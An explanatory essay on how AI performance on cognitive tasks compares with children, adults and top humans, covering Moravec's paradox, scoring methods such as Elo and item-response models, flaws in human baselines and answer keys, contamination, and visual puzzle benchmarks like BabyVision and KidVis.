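# How machine performance on cognitive tasks compares with that of children, adults and the best humans

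## The human groups machines are compared with, and the scales used

Researchers compare machines with people by giving both the same task and scoring them by the same rule. The tasks range from telling two shapes apart to proving new theorems, and the people from toddlers to world champions.

The results can look contradictory. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof that one of its internal systems had produced. It answers a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is technically correct but very hard to learn from. Eight months earlier, in *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had given leading AI models 388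 picture puzzles of a kind that young children can solve. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7% right, while adults averaged 94.1%. In a smaller pilot, the model scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

Different systems produced the proof and the puzzle score, and the puzzle score is already out of date. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's description of its 2026 model, lists scores between 81% and 91% on the same puzzles for five newer models that could write and run programs as they worked. Still, the contrast shows that asking whether AI has reached "human level" is meaningless unless we specify which humans. Hardly any adult could have found the proof, but an ordinary six-year-old would have beaten the best model of January 2026 at the puzzles.

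### Moravec's observation

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, described the same pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and specified which humans he meant. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The remark is now known as Moravec's paradox.

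Moravec recalled in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that the first AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, almost on the first try. Around 1965, laboratories connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers. Even with larger programs and more powerful machines than the chess and calculus work had needed, the laboratories could only sometimes, with luck, get an arm to find and grab a bright block on a dark table. The Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying vehicle that researchers ran until 1980, needed about 15 minutes of computation before each one-metre move through an obstacle course, so it took some five hours to cross a large room.

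Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had about a billion years to refine seeing and moving, so people do both superbly and without effort, and mistakenly think they are easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in his view it feels hard because people are bad at it. If he is right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine to do it. As Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but only in the 2010s did they match people at marking out each cat in a photograph.

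The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, but researchers ignore those that are easy for both people and machines (judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe) and mostly avoid those that are hard for both (predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts). The tasks that remain are bound to be easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, since reasoning may depend on the older abilities of perception and common sense instead of being a separate skill. He adds that computer vision, once the standard example of a hard problem, improved dramatically around 2012 using ideas that mostly predate Moravec's book.

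This objection seems right if the paradox is treated as a forecasting rule. It is weaker against the narrower remark of 1988, which was about particular tasks and was accurate about them at the time. Whether that remark still holds needs to be checked task by task.

### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

Most of the machines in recent comparisons are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers adjust these numbers until the network predicts text well, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, and sometimes sound or video, as input. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a typical case, in which Moonshot AI trained the network on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Tokens are the small pieces into which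 software cuts a model's input.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the 388 puzzles above. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. These systems may still differ a great deal on harder questions of the same type.

A model on its own only turns input into output. The harness is the software around it during a test, which can give it tools, a memory and a way to act. The harness can change a model's score by about ten points, which would be a large difference between two models. In Moonshot AI's comparison, which ProPakistani reprints with the name of each model, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 86.7% on MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, and 97.1% when it can also run Python programs.

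### The people in the comparison

The human scores that machines are compared with, called human baselines, come mostly from children of a stated age, adults without special training, trained specialists, and the best performers on record.

Studies with children vary greatly in size. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 1,020 took the tests in Colombian schools, 188 in a Canadian laboratory and 339 at home in Germany. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 models with three children aged six to seven, who averaged 95.32 out of 100, against 67.33 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The test has 500 questions, so it probably measured those three children quite well, but it gives almost no idea of how much six-year-olds differ from each other. The 28-point gap is wide enough that children of this age probably do score higher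 than GPT-5, but a gap of three or four points would mean very little with so few children.

Untrained adults usually represent "people in general" in these comparisons. They are untrained only in the test itself. For example, an adult who traces a tangled line through a picture for the first time has had decades of practice at looking at things.

How well a machine seems to do on a specialist test can depend on which people it is compared with. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which scientists wrote so that the answers would be hard to find through a web search. According to Automatio's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026), a product listing and so not an ideal source, people with doctorates score 65–74%, while non-experts score 34% even with unlimited use of the web. A machine that scored 66% would therefore have nearly twice the non-experts' score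 but be near the bottom of the experts' range.

Record holders set the top of the human scale. Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* gives the example of William Shanks, who in 1873 finished calculating π by hand to 707 digits. The work took him several years, and an error spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989 a computer passed a billion digits. The word "superhuman" is clear only when it means better than the best human on record at a stated task under stated conditions.

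These groups differ in practice as well as age, so they don't form a single scale that a person moves up just by growing older. A ten-year-old who has taken chess lessons for three years will usually beat an adult who learned the rules that morning. In the GPQA comparison, training separates the people with science doctorates from the non-experts, and age has little to do with it. Age and practice are hard to separate in childhood because schooling advances with age. In the tests that Tan and colleagues use, for example, only the older children see questions on fractions.

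Some comparisons include no human test results. Nautilus' *Who's Smarter* (2024) compared language models with "the 5-year-old" in five categories, including language and emotional intelligence, and named the child the winner without reporting a test of any child. The article is lighthearted, but technical documents also use vague baselines. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, developers should state how many people took the human test and how its conditions differed from the machine's.

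### Raw scores and the correction for guessing

The simplest way to express a machine's performance is to give its raw score beside the human mean, such as 49.7% against 94.1%. Some raw scores measure more than the share of correct answers. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, the score depends partly on how many actions a player needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model of that name beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels.

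Multiple-choice tests distort raw scores, because guessing earns marks. The usual remedy measures both scores from the level of pure chance:

corrected score = (machine − chance) / (human − chance)

If people score 95% and a machine scores 60% on a test with four options per question, the machine's raw score is 60/95, or 63%, of the human score. Random guessing would earn 25%, so the machine is 35 points above chance and the people are 70 points above it. The machine's score relative to people, corrected for guessing, is therefore 35/70, or 50%.

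Correcting for guessing matters more when a question has fewer options. In Tan and colleagues' mental rotation task, the child or the model picks which of two shapes is a rotated copy of another. All the models scored at about chance. That means a raw score of about 50%, which looks like partial ability but falls to roughly zero after correction. In *BabyVision*, 253 of the 388 puzzles require a written answer instead of a choice, so guessing hardly helps and the raw scores need much less adjustment.

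### Percentiles

A percentile is the percentage of a human reference group that scored lower. A machine at the 90th percentile of twelve-year-olds outscored 90% of them. The same raw score might be at a much lower percentile among adults, so a percentile can't be interpreted without knowing the reference group.

Percentiles need a large comparison group to be precise. With three children, a machine can only have beaten none, one, two or all of them. Percentiles also compress differences at the top of the range. If human scores follow a bell curve, a score one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the mean is at about the 84th percentile, two is at about the 98th and three is at about the 99.9th. The second standard deviation therefore adds about 14 percentile points, and the third adds only about 2. The scale ends at the best person in the group, so a machine slightly better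 than that person gets the same percentile as one that is vastly better.

### Elo ratings

Games have no list of questions to mark, so players get ratings from their results against each other. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the standard system for chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the score that A can expect is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula. Suppose A is 700 points weaker. Then 700/400 is 1.75, 10 to the power 1.75 is about 56, and E is 1/57, a little under 2%. Over a hundred games A could expect about two points, perhaps from four draws and no wins.

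| Rating gap | Expected score of the weaker player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 700 | 2% |

Elo ratings have no ceiling, so unlike percentiles they can show how far a machine is beyond the best human. However, they have meaning only within the pool of players who produced them. Developers now also use them to rate language models, based on contests in which people judge two models' work side by side. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* quotes ratings of 1,678 for Kimi K3 and 1,634 for Claude Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web pages. Under the standard formula, that 44-point gap means Kimi K3 should beat Claude Fable 5 about 56% of the time. The ratings do not show that either model is equal to a chess player rated 1,650, or to any human web designer, since the pool included no human designers.

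### Item-response models

The remaining method treats every question as if it were an opponent. An item-response model gives each person an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and puts both on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that the person answers correctly is

P = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ))

When a person's ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 88% when ability is two units above difficulty, and 12% when it is two units below. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with the question in place of the other player. One unit of θ corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

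Tan and colleagues need such a model because the software chose questions to suit each child's level, to avoid boredom and frustration. The percentage correct is therefore a poor way to compare children, since a five-year-old and a twelve-year-old could both get 70% on very different material. The model estimates θ from which questions a child got right and how hard they were. It also allows for guessing by setting a minimum value for P that depends on the number of options.

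In principle, a machine could be placed on the same scale and said to perform like a typical eight-year-old. For that to be informative, the questions that are hard for children should also be hard for the machine. Tan and colleagues compared each question's difficulty for children with how often the models got it right, and found correlations that were mostly positive but small. The children did relatively better than the models on addition and relatively worse on fractions. Flat shapes were easier to rotate than solid ones for the children, but harder for the models. A machine could therefore match the eight-year-olds' ability score while failing questions that most of them find easy.

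## What makes a comparison between people and machines fair

Every scale described above needs a human score, and researchers choose whom to test, how much to pay them, how long to give them and how to combine their answers. These choices can determine whether a machine is rated above or below "human level".

### The superhuman scores on SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE is a set of ten English-language tasks from 2019, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the leaderboard, and some researchers called the systems above it superhuman. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), examined where the human scores came from.

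On almost all the tasks, people answered a small sample of the questions, while the machines answered the full set. For the yes-or-no task, BoolQ, the human score came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. People scored 89.0%, and the highest score among the five leading systems was 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 randomly chosen questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the machine's lead of 3.4 points may be due only to which questions people happened to get.

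Pay also varied widely. The workers behind one task's human score earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on six other tasks earned $23.75. Some of the official answers were also wrong. In one item, the passage states that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader is marked wrong here, whereas a system trained on similar questions might learn an accidental pattern that leads it to the official answer.

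Some of the choices probably favoured people. On six tasks, SuperGLUE admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round. Declerck and colleagues conclude that nobody had good evidence for or against superhuman language understanding. The systems they examined are now obsolete, but a weak human baseline is still a problem when better models are compared with it.

### How many people, and whose score counts

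Suppose three people take a test and score 60%, 70% and 80%. Their average is 70% and the standard deviation is 10 points. The margin of error on the average is

margin = t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of people and t is a multiplier from statistical tables. The multiplier is larger for small samples, because three scores also give a poor idea of how much people vary. For 95% confidence it is 4.3 with three people and 2.0 with sixty.

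With three people, the margin is 4.3 × 10 / √3, or about 25 points. The true average for the population they come from could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 95%. Sixty people with the same average and spread give a margin of about 2.6 points, so the range is 67% to 73%. A machine that scores 80% is clearly better than the average person in the second case. In the first, we can't tell. (The formula assumes that the people are a random sample and that scores roughly follow a bell curve.)

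The same three people also provide several possible human lines. Their average is 70% and the best of them scored 80%. If each question has two options and the group answers by majority vote, the group is right whenever at least two members are right. Assuming that their mistakes are unrelated, this happens with probability

(0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.79

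A machine that scores 75% therefore does better than the average person but worse than both the best person and the vote. Real groups usually gain less from voting because people tend to make the same mistakes. If a trick question fools most of them, the vote is wrong too.

The best person's score also depends on how many people took part. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three people will score about 78% on average, and the best of sixty about 93%. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert line, with at least two experts per task. Because the best attempts on different tasks can come from different people, this line may be higher than any single expert's overall score. It may also be well below what the best researcher in the field could do, since as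 few as two experts may have attempted a task.

Testing more people helps only if they resemble the population of interest. For *PICon* (2026), which measures how consistently AI characters answer in interviews, researchers tested people in five waves and stopped at 63, when the averages were no longer changing much. Each check compared everyone tested so far with everyone tested before the latest wave. Most people were in both groups, so a large difference was unlikely. The researchers also asked participants to recruit others, which they acknowledge limits how representative the group is. Even so, 63 people are far better than the single annotator behind the best-known human score on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs.

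### Pay, time, tools and attempts

No choice of reference group is neutral. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That seems reasonable for questions about ordinary educated adults, but the resulting baseline would probably be too high for adults in general and would reveal little about specialists. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports separate scores for 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers rather than one "human" score, but 12 people are too few to estimate any group's performance precisely.

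People also need a reason to try. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed studies of people making decisions with AI help and found 88 that described the parts of their payment scheme. Of these, 47 offered a bonus on top of the basic fee, and 41 mentioned only the basic fee. On a flat fee, a participant who guesses quickly earns as much as one who thinks, so the score partly measures effort. Some researchers add attention checks. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, some scenarios told people which option to select, to catch anyone who wasn't reading.

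Time pressure and tiredness lower human scores and have no direct equivalent for machines. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without fatigue. The *AwarenessBench* test could take a person up to five hours, and its instructions recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes. By contrast, the instructions for SQuAD, an older reading test, advised the workers whose answers produced the human score to finish five questions in two minutes.

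Studies also differ in which tools they allow people to use. Participants in *AwarenessBench* could use calculators but not search engines or chatbots. The 424 people in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could use the internet and AI tools, provided they didn't rely entirely on AI. Some scores in the second study's human baseline may therefore partly reflect a chatbot's ability.

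A fair comparison gives people and machines the same instructions and the same number of attempts, though the number of attempts is easier to overlook. People in *GAIN* read the same text as the models and differed only in how they replied, by clicking a button instead of producing formatted text. A system that solves a problem half the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries about 97% of the time. If the machine gets five tries and the person gets one, the extra tries could account for most of the gap between their scores.

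Readers can make allowances for these differences only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, also recommends reporting participants' qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. Each report included several of the recommended details about its tests, but coverage was inconsistent, and a few details were missing from all three. Declerck and colleagues also suggest publishing each person's individual answers, which seems especially useful because anyone could then work out the average, the best score and the majority vote.

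### Performance and competence

Testing people and machines under identical conditions can still be unfair when they take in information or give answers in different ways. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A fluent speaker who gets lost in a very long sentence performs badly because of limited memory, despite knowing the grammar.

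Firestone takes his method from research on infants and animals. Babies often drop their toys, which may be because they don't know that unsupported objects fall or just because they have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which Firestone takes as evidence that they do know about falling. The same approach can confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

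To compare people and machines fairly, Firestone recommends imposing human limits on the machine, imposing machine limits on people, or adapting the task to each. His example of the first involves adversarial images, which are pictures with small alterations that cause a network to misidentify them. People usually can't see the alterations, and some researchers concluded that networks must process images in a completely different way. Elsayed and colleagues put a simulated human retina in front of several networks and searched for alterations that still fooled them. The alterations that made the networks classify a cat as a dog now also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture only briefly called it a dog.

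Image networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as, say, a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "black and white bars". In an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, people who had to pick from some of the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Adapting a task to people and machines may mean showing them different material. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain point. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but those tests used patches chosen using human responses. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose patches using the network's responses, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

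Firestone also describes a gap that remained after this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all performed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks had the same answer options, and blurry human eyesight could hardly explain why people did better. But the finding concerns particular networks of the 2010s and doesn't establish a limit for machines in general. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) warns that human bias can distort how researchers interpret such results. It also reports that feedback connections might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks, although earlier work had suggested they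 were.

Firestone argues persuasively that a machine can fail a test of an ability it has. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites later work by Hu and Frank, who found that incidental demands of a task can also mask what a language model is able to do. But a machine's defenders can always blame the test, so that explanation needs its own experiment, like the one with the simulated retina.

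The opposite mistake is to infer an ability from a good score. BERT, a language model from 2018, came close to human accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to research that Declerck and colleagues review, much of its success came from cues in wording and grammar. Its accuracy fell to chance or below on questions designed to make those cues misleading.

People's scores need as much scrutiny as machines' scores. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Testing people on the same questions as machines is the obvious way to correct it.

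### Systems with their tools

Someone deciding whether to use an AI system for accounting may reasonably reply that none of this matters to them. They want to know whether the accounts will be correct, and they don't mind if the system uses a calculator. Taking the calculator away to make the test fairer would make the result less useful to them.

I don't think this reply conflicts with Firestone's argument, because he asks whether machines and people have similar underlying abilities, which he explicitly separates from the engineering goal of building capable machines.

 

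Tests with restricted tools help show what a model can do by itself, while tests of the whole system, including its harness, show what it can do for a user. The fair human comparison for the whole system is a person who also has their normal tools. The newer models' *BabyVision* scores, for example, show how well those systems perform with the help of programs, but not that they see shapes as an adult does. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the harness.

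*TasteVal* combines the two approaches. Its experts could use AI to write their code but not to design experiments or interpret the results, so the human score mainly reflects their own research judgement. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a growing case for also testing people and AI working together. Such tests would be closer to how many people use these systems, but a joint score can't show how much the machine could do alone.

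### Contamination

A test is also unfair if one side has already seen the questions. For a model, this is called contamination, and it happens when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and published benchmarks easily end up in it. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

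A model can score much higher on questions that overlap with its training material. Declerck and colleagues cite an experiment in which BART, an early language model, answered a set of factual questions. It scored 76% on questions that overlapped with its training material, and below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged 45% of the questions it checked from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, as contaminated. It also flagged 38% of those from ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and 6% of those from a test of common sense. A flag doesn't prove that any particular model memorised the answer, or that it would have failed the question if it hadn't. Outsiders often can't find out, because they can't inspect the training data. In 2025 critics suggested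 that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, which the company disputed.

### Faulty answer keys

Stanford HAI also reports that error rates on widely used benchmarks reach 42%, the rate it gives for GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. The 42% figure seems to be a misreading of its source.

The source is *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). They looked for questions with odd patterns of answers, such as those that strong models tended to get wrong and weak models right. Experts then inspected the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the worst benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. The *AI Index* appears to have printed the 42 as a percentage. Even the 84% applies only to questions already flagged as suspicious, so neither percentage is the error rate of GSM8K as a whole.

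Truong and colleagues, citing earlier work, say about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, but the labels they use mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or about 9%. Some of these questions are ambiguous, and others have plainly wrong answers. In one problem, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300, and the answer key lists the total as $2,280 instead of $2,180.

The share is much higher if it includes faults in the automatic marking. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions, they judged about 30 invalid, nearly all because of marking faults. On one question, the software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

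If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a flawless person or machine will score only about 95%. Bad marking may lower only the machine's score, if a human marker would have accepted the same answer from a person. Corrections can also change how machines rank against each other. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second after researchers revised the questions.

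## Visual tasks that young children can solve

Most people can easily follow a line through a tangle or find two matching shapes in a crowded picture. Moravec's observation suggests that such tasks should be hard for machines. At the start of 2026 they were, although machines had been good at naming the objects in photographs for years. By July, developers were reporting scores close to those of adults on the same puzzles. However, these models could run programs on the pictures, so it is harder to tell what had improved.

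### The BabyVision puzzles

Chen and colleagues based *BabyVision* on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They picked about 100 example pictures and searched the web for similar ones, which gave them roughly 4,000 candidates. Annotators then wrote questions and worked solutions for the suitable pictures, and a question went into the test only if two experts agreed on its answer. The final test has 388 questions of 22 kinds, which involve telling similar shapes apart, tracking lines, judging three-dimensional structure and continuing visual patterns.

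Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the full set. The table gives percentage scores from January 2026 on six of the 22 kinds of task.

| Kind of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines Observation (tracing curves through crossings) | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Connect the Lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
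| Count 3D Blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Find the Same | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Rotation Patterns | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 |
| All 22 kinds | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

The adult scores are a little odd because they are exactly 100% on nine of the 22 kinds of task, which together make up more than a third of the test. If these scores are averages over 16 people, those people gave more than 2,000 answers without an error, yet made many mistakes on the other kinds. This is possible, but perfect scores would be much more likely if the answers were pooled, for example by majority vote. If the 94.1% is a pooled score, the typical adult probably scores somewhat lower.

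The comparison with children is much rougher. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school population, took a short 20-question version during a 45-minute class. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that consistently scored above the three-year-olds. It scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of only four questions. This suggests that the model was somewhere between the two ages, but the test is too short to place it much more precisely.

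Chen and colleagues also write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. The model got about four fewer of the 20 questions right than the six-year-olds, and the three-year-olds did worse still, so they must have missed more than four or so.

### Tangled lines and hidden blocks

In one puzzle, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup to a blue bin, an old newspaper to a yellow bin and an apple core to a green bin. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed the cup's line down the left side of the picture, along the bottom and up to the green bin, because it switched to a different line at a crossing. It also matched the apple core to the blue bin. It got the newspaper right, but only by assigning it the remaining line.

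People tend to keep following a smooth curve when other lines cross it. Chen and colleagues think that the models instead turn the curve into a series of instructions, with a new choice at every crossing. If so, small error rates compound quickly. A system that chose correctly at 90% of crossings would get through ten of them without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Counting blocks is difficult for a different reason. Some of the blocks are hidden in the drawing, so a viewer has to infer that a block on the third level has two more underneath it. A stack with columns 3, 2, 2 and 1 blocks high contains eight blocks, however many are visible. Adding the heights is easy, so the models presumably had trouble getting them from the picture. The best multimodal model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, scored only 21.2%.

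In a related puzzle, the solver sees a solid structure and has to pick its outline as seen from the right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the structure as a row of columns with heights 4, 4, 3 and 2, and chose the outline that matched. The answer was wrong because the description left out part of the structure. The models in Tan and colleagues' study also had trouble with imagined views, and scored at about chance on mental rotation.

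### The verbalization bottleneck

Chen and colleagues attribute all these failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that current models translate a picture into a language-like form before reasoning about it. This translation would preserve "a red car on a road" but lose anything that language can't express well, such as the exact curve of an edge.

Some of the results fit this account. Models did comparatively well on patterns whose rule can be stated in words, such as a shape turning by the same amount at each step. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 new puzzles of the same general types and rewarded it for correct answers. Its overall *BabyVision* score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on tracking lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that the training mainly encouraged longer written reasoning, which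 helps little with following a line. The drop amounts to about one question, so it is safer to conclude only that tracking did not improve.

Another of their experiments fits this theory less well. They gave 280 of the puzzles to image generators, which answer by drawing on the picture rather than in words. The best of the three, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right. All three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines, where drawing should have helped most if words were the main obstacle. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because image generators may have other weaknesses and a drawn path was marked correct only if it followed exactly the same route as the reference solution.

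*KidVis*, by Wang and colleagues, suggests another cause. Image networks usually cut a picture into small square patches before processing it, which may break up continuous lines. If so, the problem arises before the model has anything to put into words. Neither group ran an experiment that separates the two explanations, and both could be partly right.

### KidVis and reading clocks

GPT-5 had the best score of any model in *KidVis*, 67.33, against 95.32 for the three children. Its results varied widely across the ten multiple-choice tasks. It scored 82.00 on those involving visual memory but only 48.00 on those involving tracking, where the children averaged 95.78.

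The lowest-scoring models averaged about 24%, which suggests that most questions have four options. After a correction for guessing based on that assumption, GPT-5's score was about 60% of the children's overall and about a third of theirs on tracking. But tracking was not the weakest area for every model in *BabyVision*. GPT-5.2 did worse at telling similar shapes apart (27.3%) than at tracking (34.9%).

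Wang and colleagues also found mistakes that have little to do with fine detail. When a picture showed something unnatural, such as a cat with five legs, models often gave the number a normal animal would have. A fifth leg is easy to see and describe, so the models' general knowledge about cats seems to have outweighed what was in the picture.

One of the ten tasks is reading an analogue clock, which children usually learn in school around this age. The reader must tell the hands apart by their length and thickness, then judge their angles. At 2:35 the minute hand points at the 7, and the hour hand is a little past halfway between the 2 and the 3. Someone who mixes up the hands will read this as about 7:13. A careful reader could notice the mistake, because at 7:13 the hour hand would be slightly past the 7.

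The models' reasoning about clocks was often too coarse to tell the time to the minute. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model described a hand as "pointing near 7". One minute is only six degrees on the dial, so a minute hand near the 7 could mean 33 or 37 minutes past the hour.

Clock reading is one of three tasks that count towards a spatial score, along with a task on positions and viewpoints and a task on assembling jigsaws. The children scored 93.78, GPT-5 67.33 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.00. If the three tasks have equal weight, the children must have averaged at least 81 on clock reading, even if they got perfect scores on the other two tasks. For GPT-5 the same calculation gives a minimum of only 2, so it could have been good at clocks and poor at jigsaws, or the reverse. Both models date from 2025, and their scores are probably a poor guide to what newer models can do.

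### Scores with and without Python

Moonshot AI published *BabyVision* results for five newer models in July 2026, about six months after the original scores. Using Python, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, Kimi K3 85.7%, GPT-5.5 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.2%. The best score is 3.6 points, or about 14 questions, below the adults' score.

The simplest way a program can help with a visual puzzle is to crop and enlarge part of the picture, so that small details take up more of the model's input. It can also lay one figure over another and subtract the colours, which leaves only the differences. In a maze, it can treat the open areas as a network of points and search for a route, which computers have been able to do for decades. Programs are less suited to puzzles with hidden blocks, because the image contains no trace of those blocks to process. Moonshot AI gives only overall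 scores, so it isn't clear which kinds of puzzle improved most.

The same model must be tested with and without tools to separate their effect from improvements in the model. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published this comparison for Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from the generation that Alibaba (2026) launched in August. The table combines Qwen's results with some from Moonshot AI's tests, in per cent.

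| Test | Model | Without programs | With programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| BabyVision | Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| ZeroBench (very hard picture questions, best of five tries) | Claude Fable 5 | 23 | 46 |
| ZeroBench | Kimi K3 | 23 | 41 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5 | 89.9 |
| CharXiv | Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images) | Kimi K3 | 81.6 | 83.4 |

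The benefit varies widely. On *BabyVision*, the two Qwen models score almost the same without programs, but programs add 20 points to one model's score and about 6 to the other's. Access to Python is therefore only part of the explanation, since a model also has to use programs when they would help and write ones that work on the picture. The gains on MMMU-Pro are small, perhaps because its questions depend more on subject knowledge than on measuring anything in the image.

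Models have also improved without tools since January. Without programs, Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9%, while Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, scored 65.7%. That is also 16 points above Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score in January. Chen and colleagues had suggested that progress might require new architectures, or basic network designs. But according to Qwen, Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, so much of the improvement seems to have come from better training. Without programs, Qwen3.8-27B still scores 28 points below the adults.

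Comparing scores across the two conditions can be misleading. Qwen reports a score of 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 without programs, while Opus 4.8 scores 81.2% with them. The difference of nearly 69 points combines the effect of changes to the model with the effect of using programs, and the two effects can't be separated using these two scores alone.

### How close the newer models are to people

The adults in *BabyVision* had no Python, but they already scored 94.1%, so it could have added at most six points and made little difference to the size of the gap. The use of Python matters more for what the scores mean, since a model that solves a maze with a search program hasn't shown that it can follow a path by looking at it. A robot or driving system would need that ability if it had no time to write a program for each new scene.

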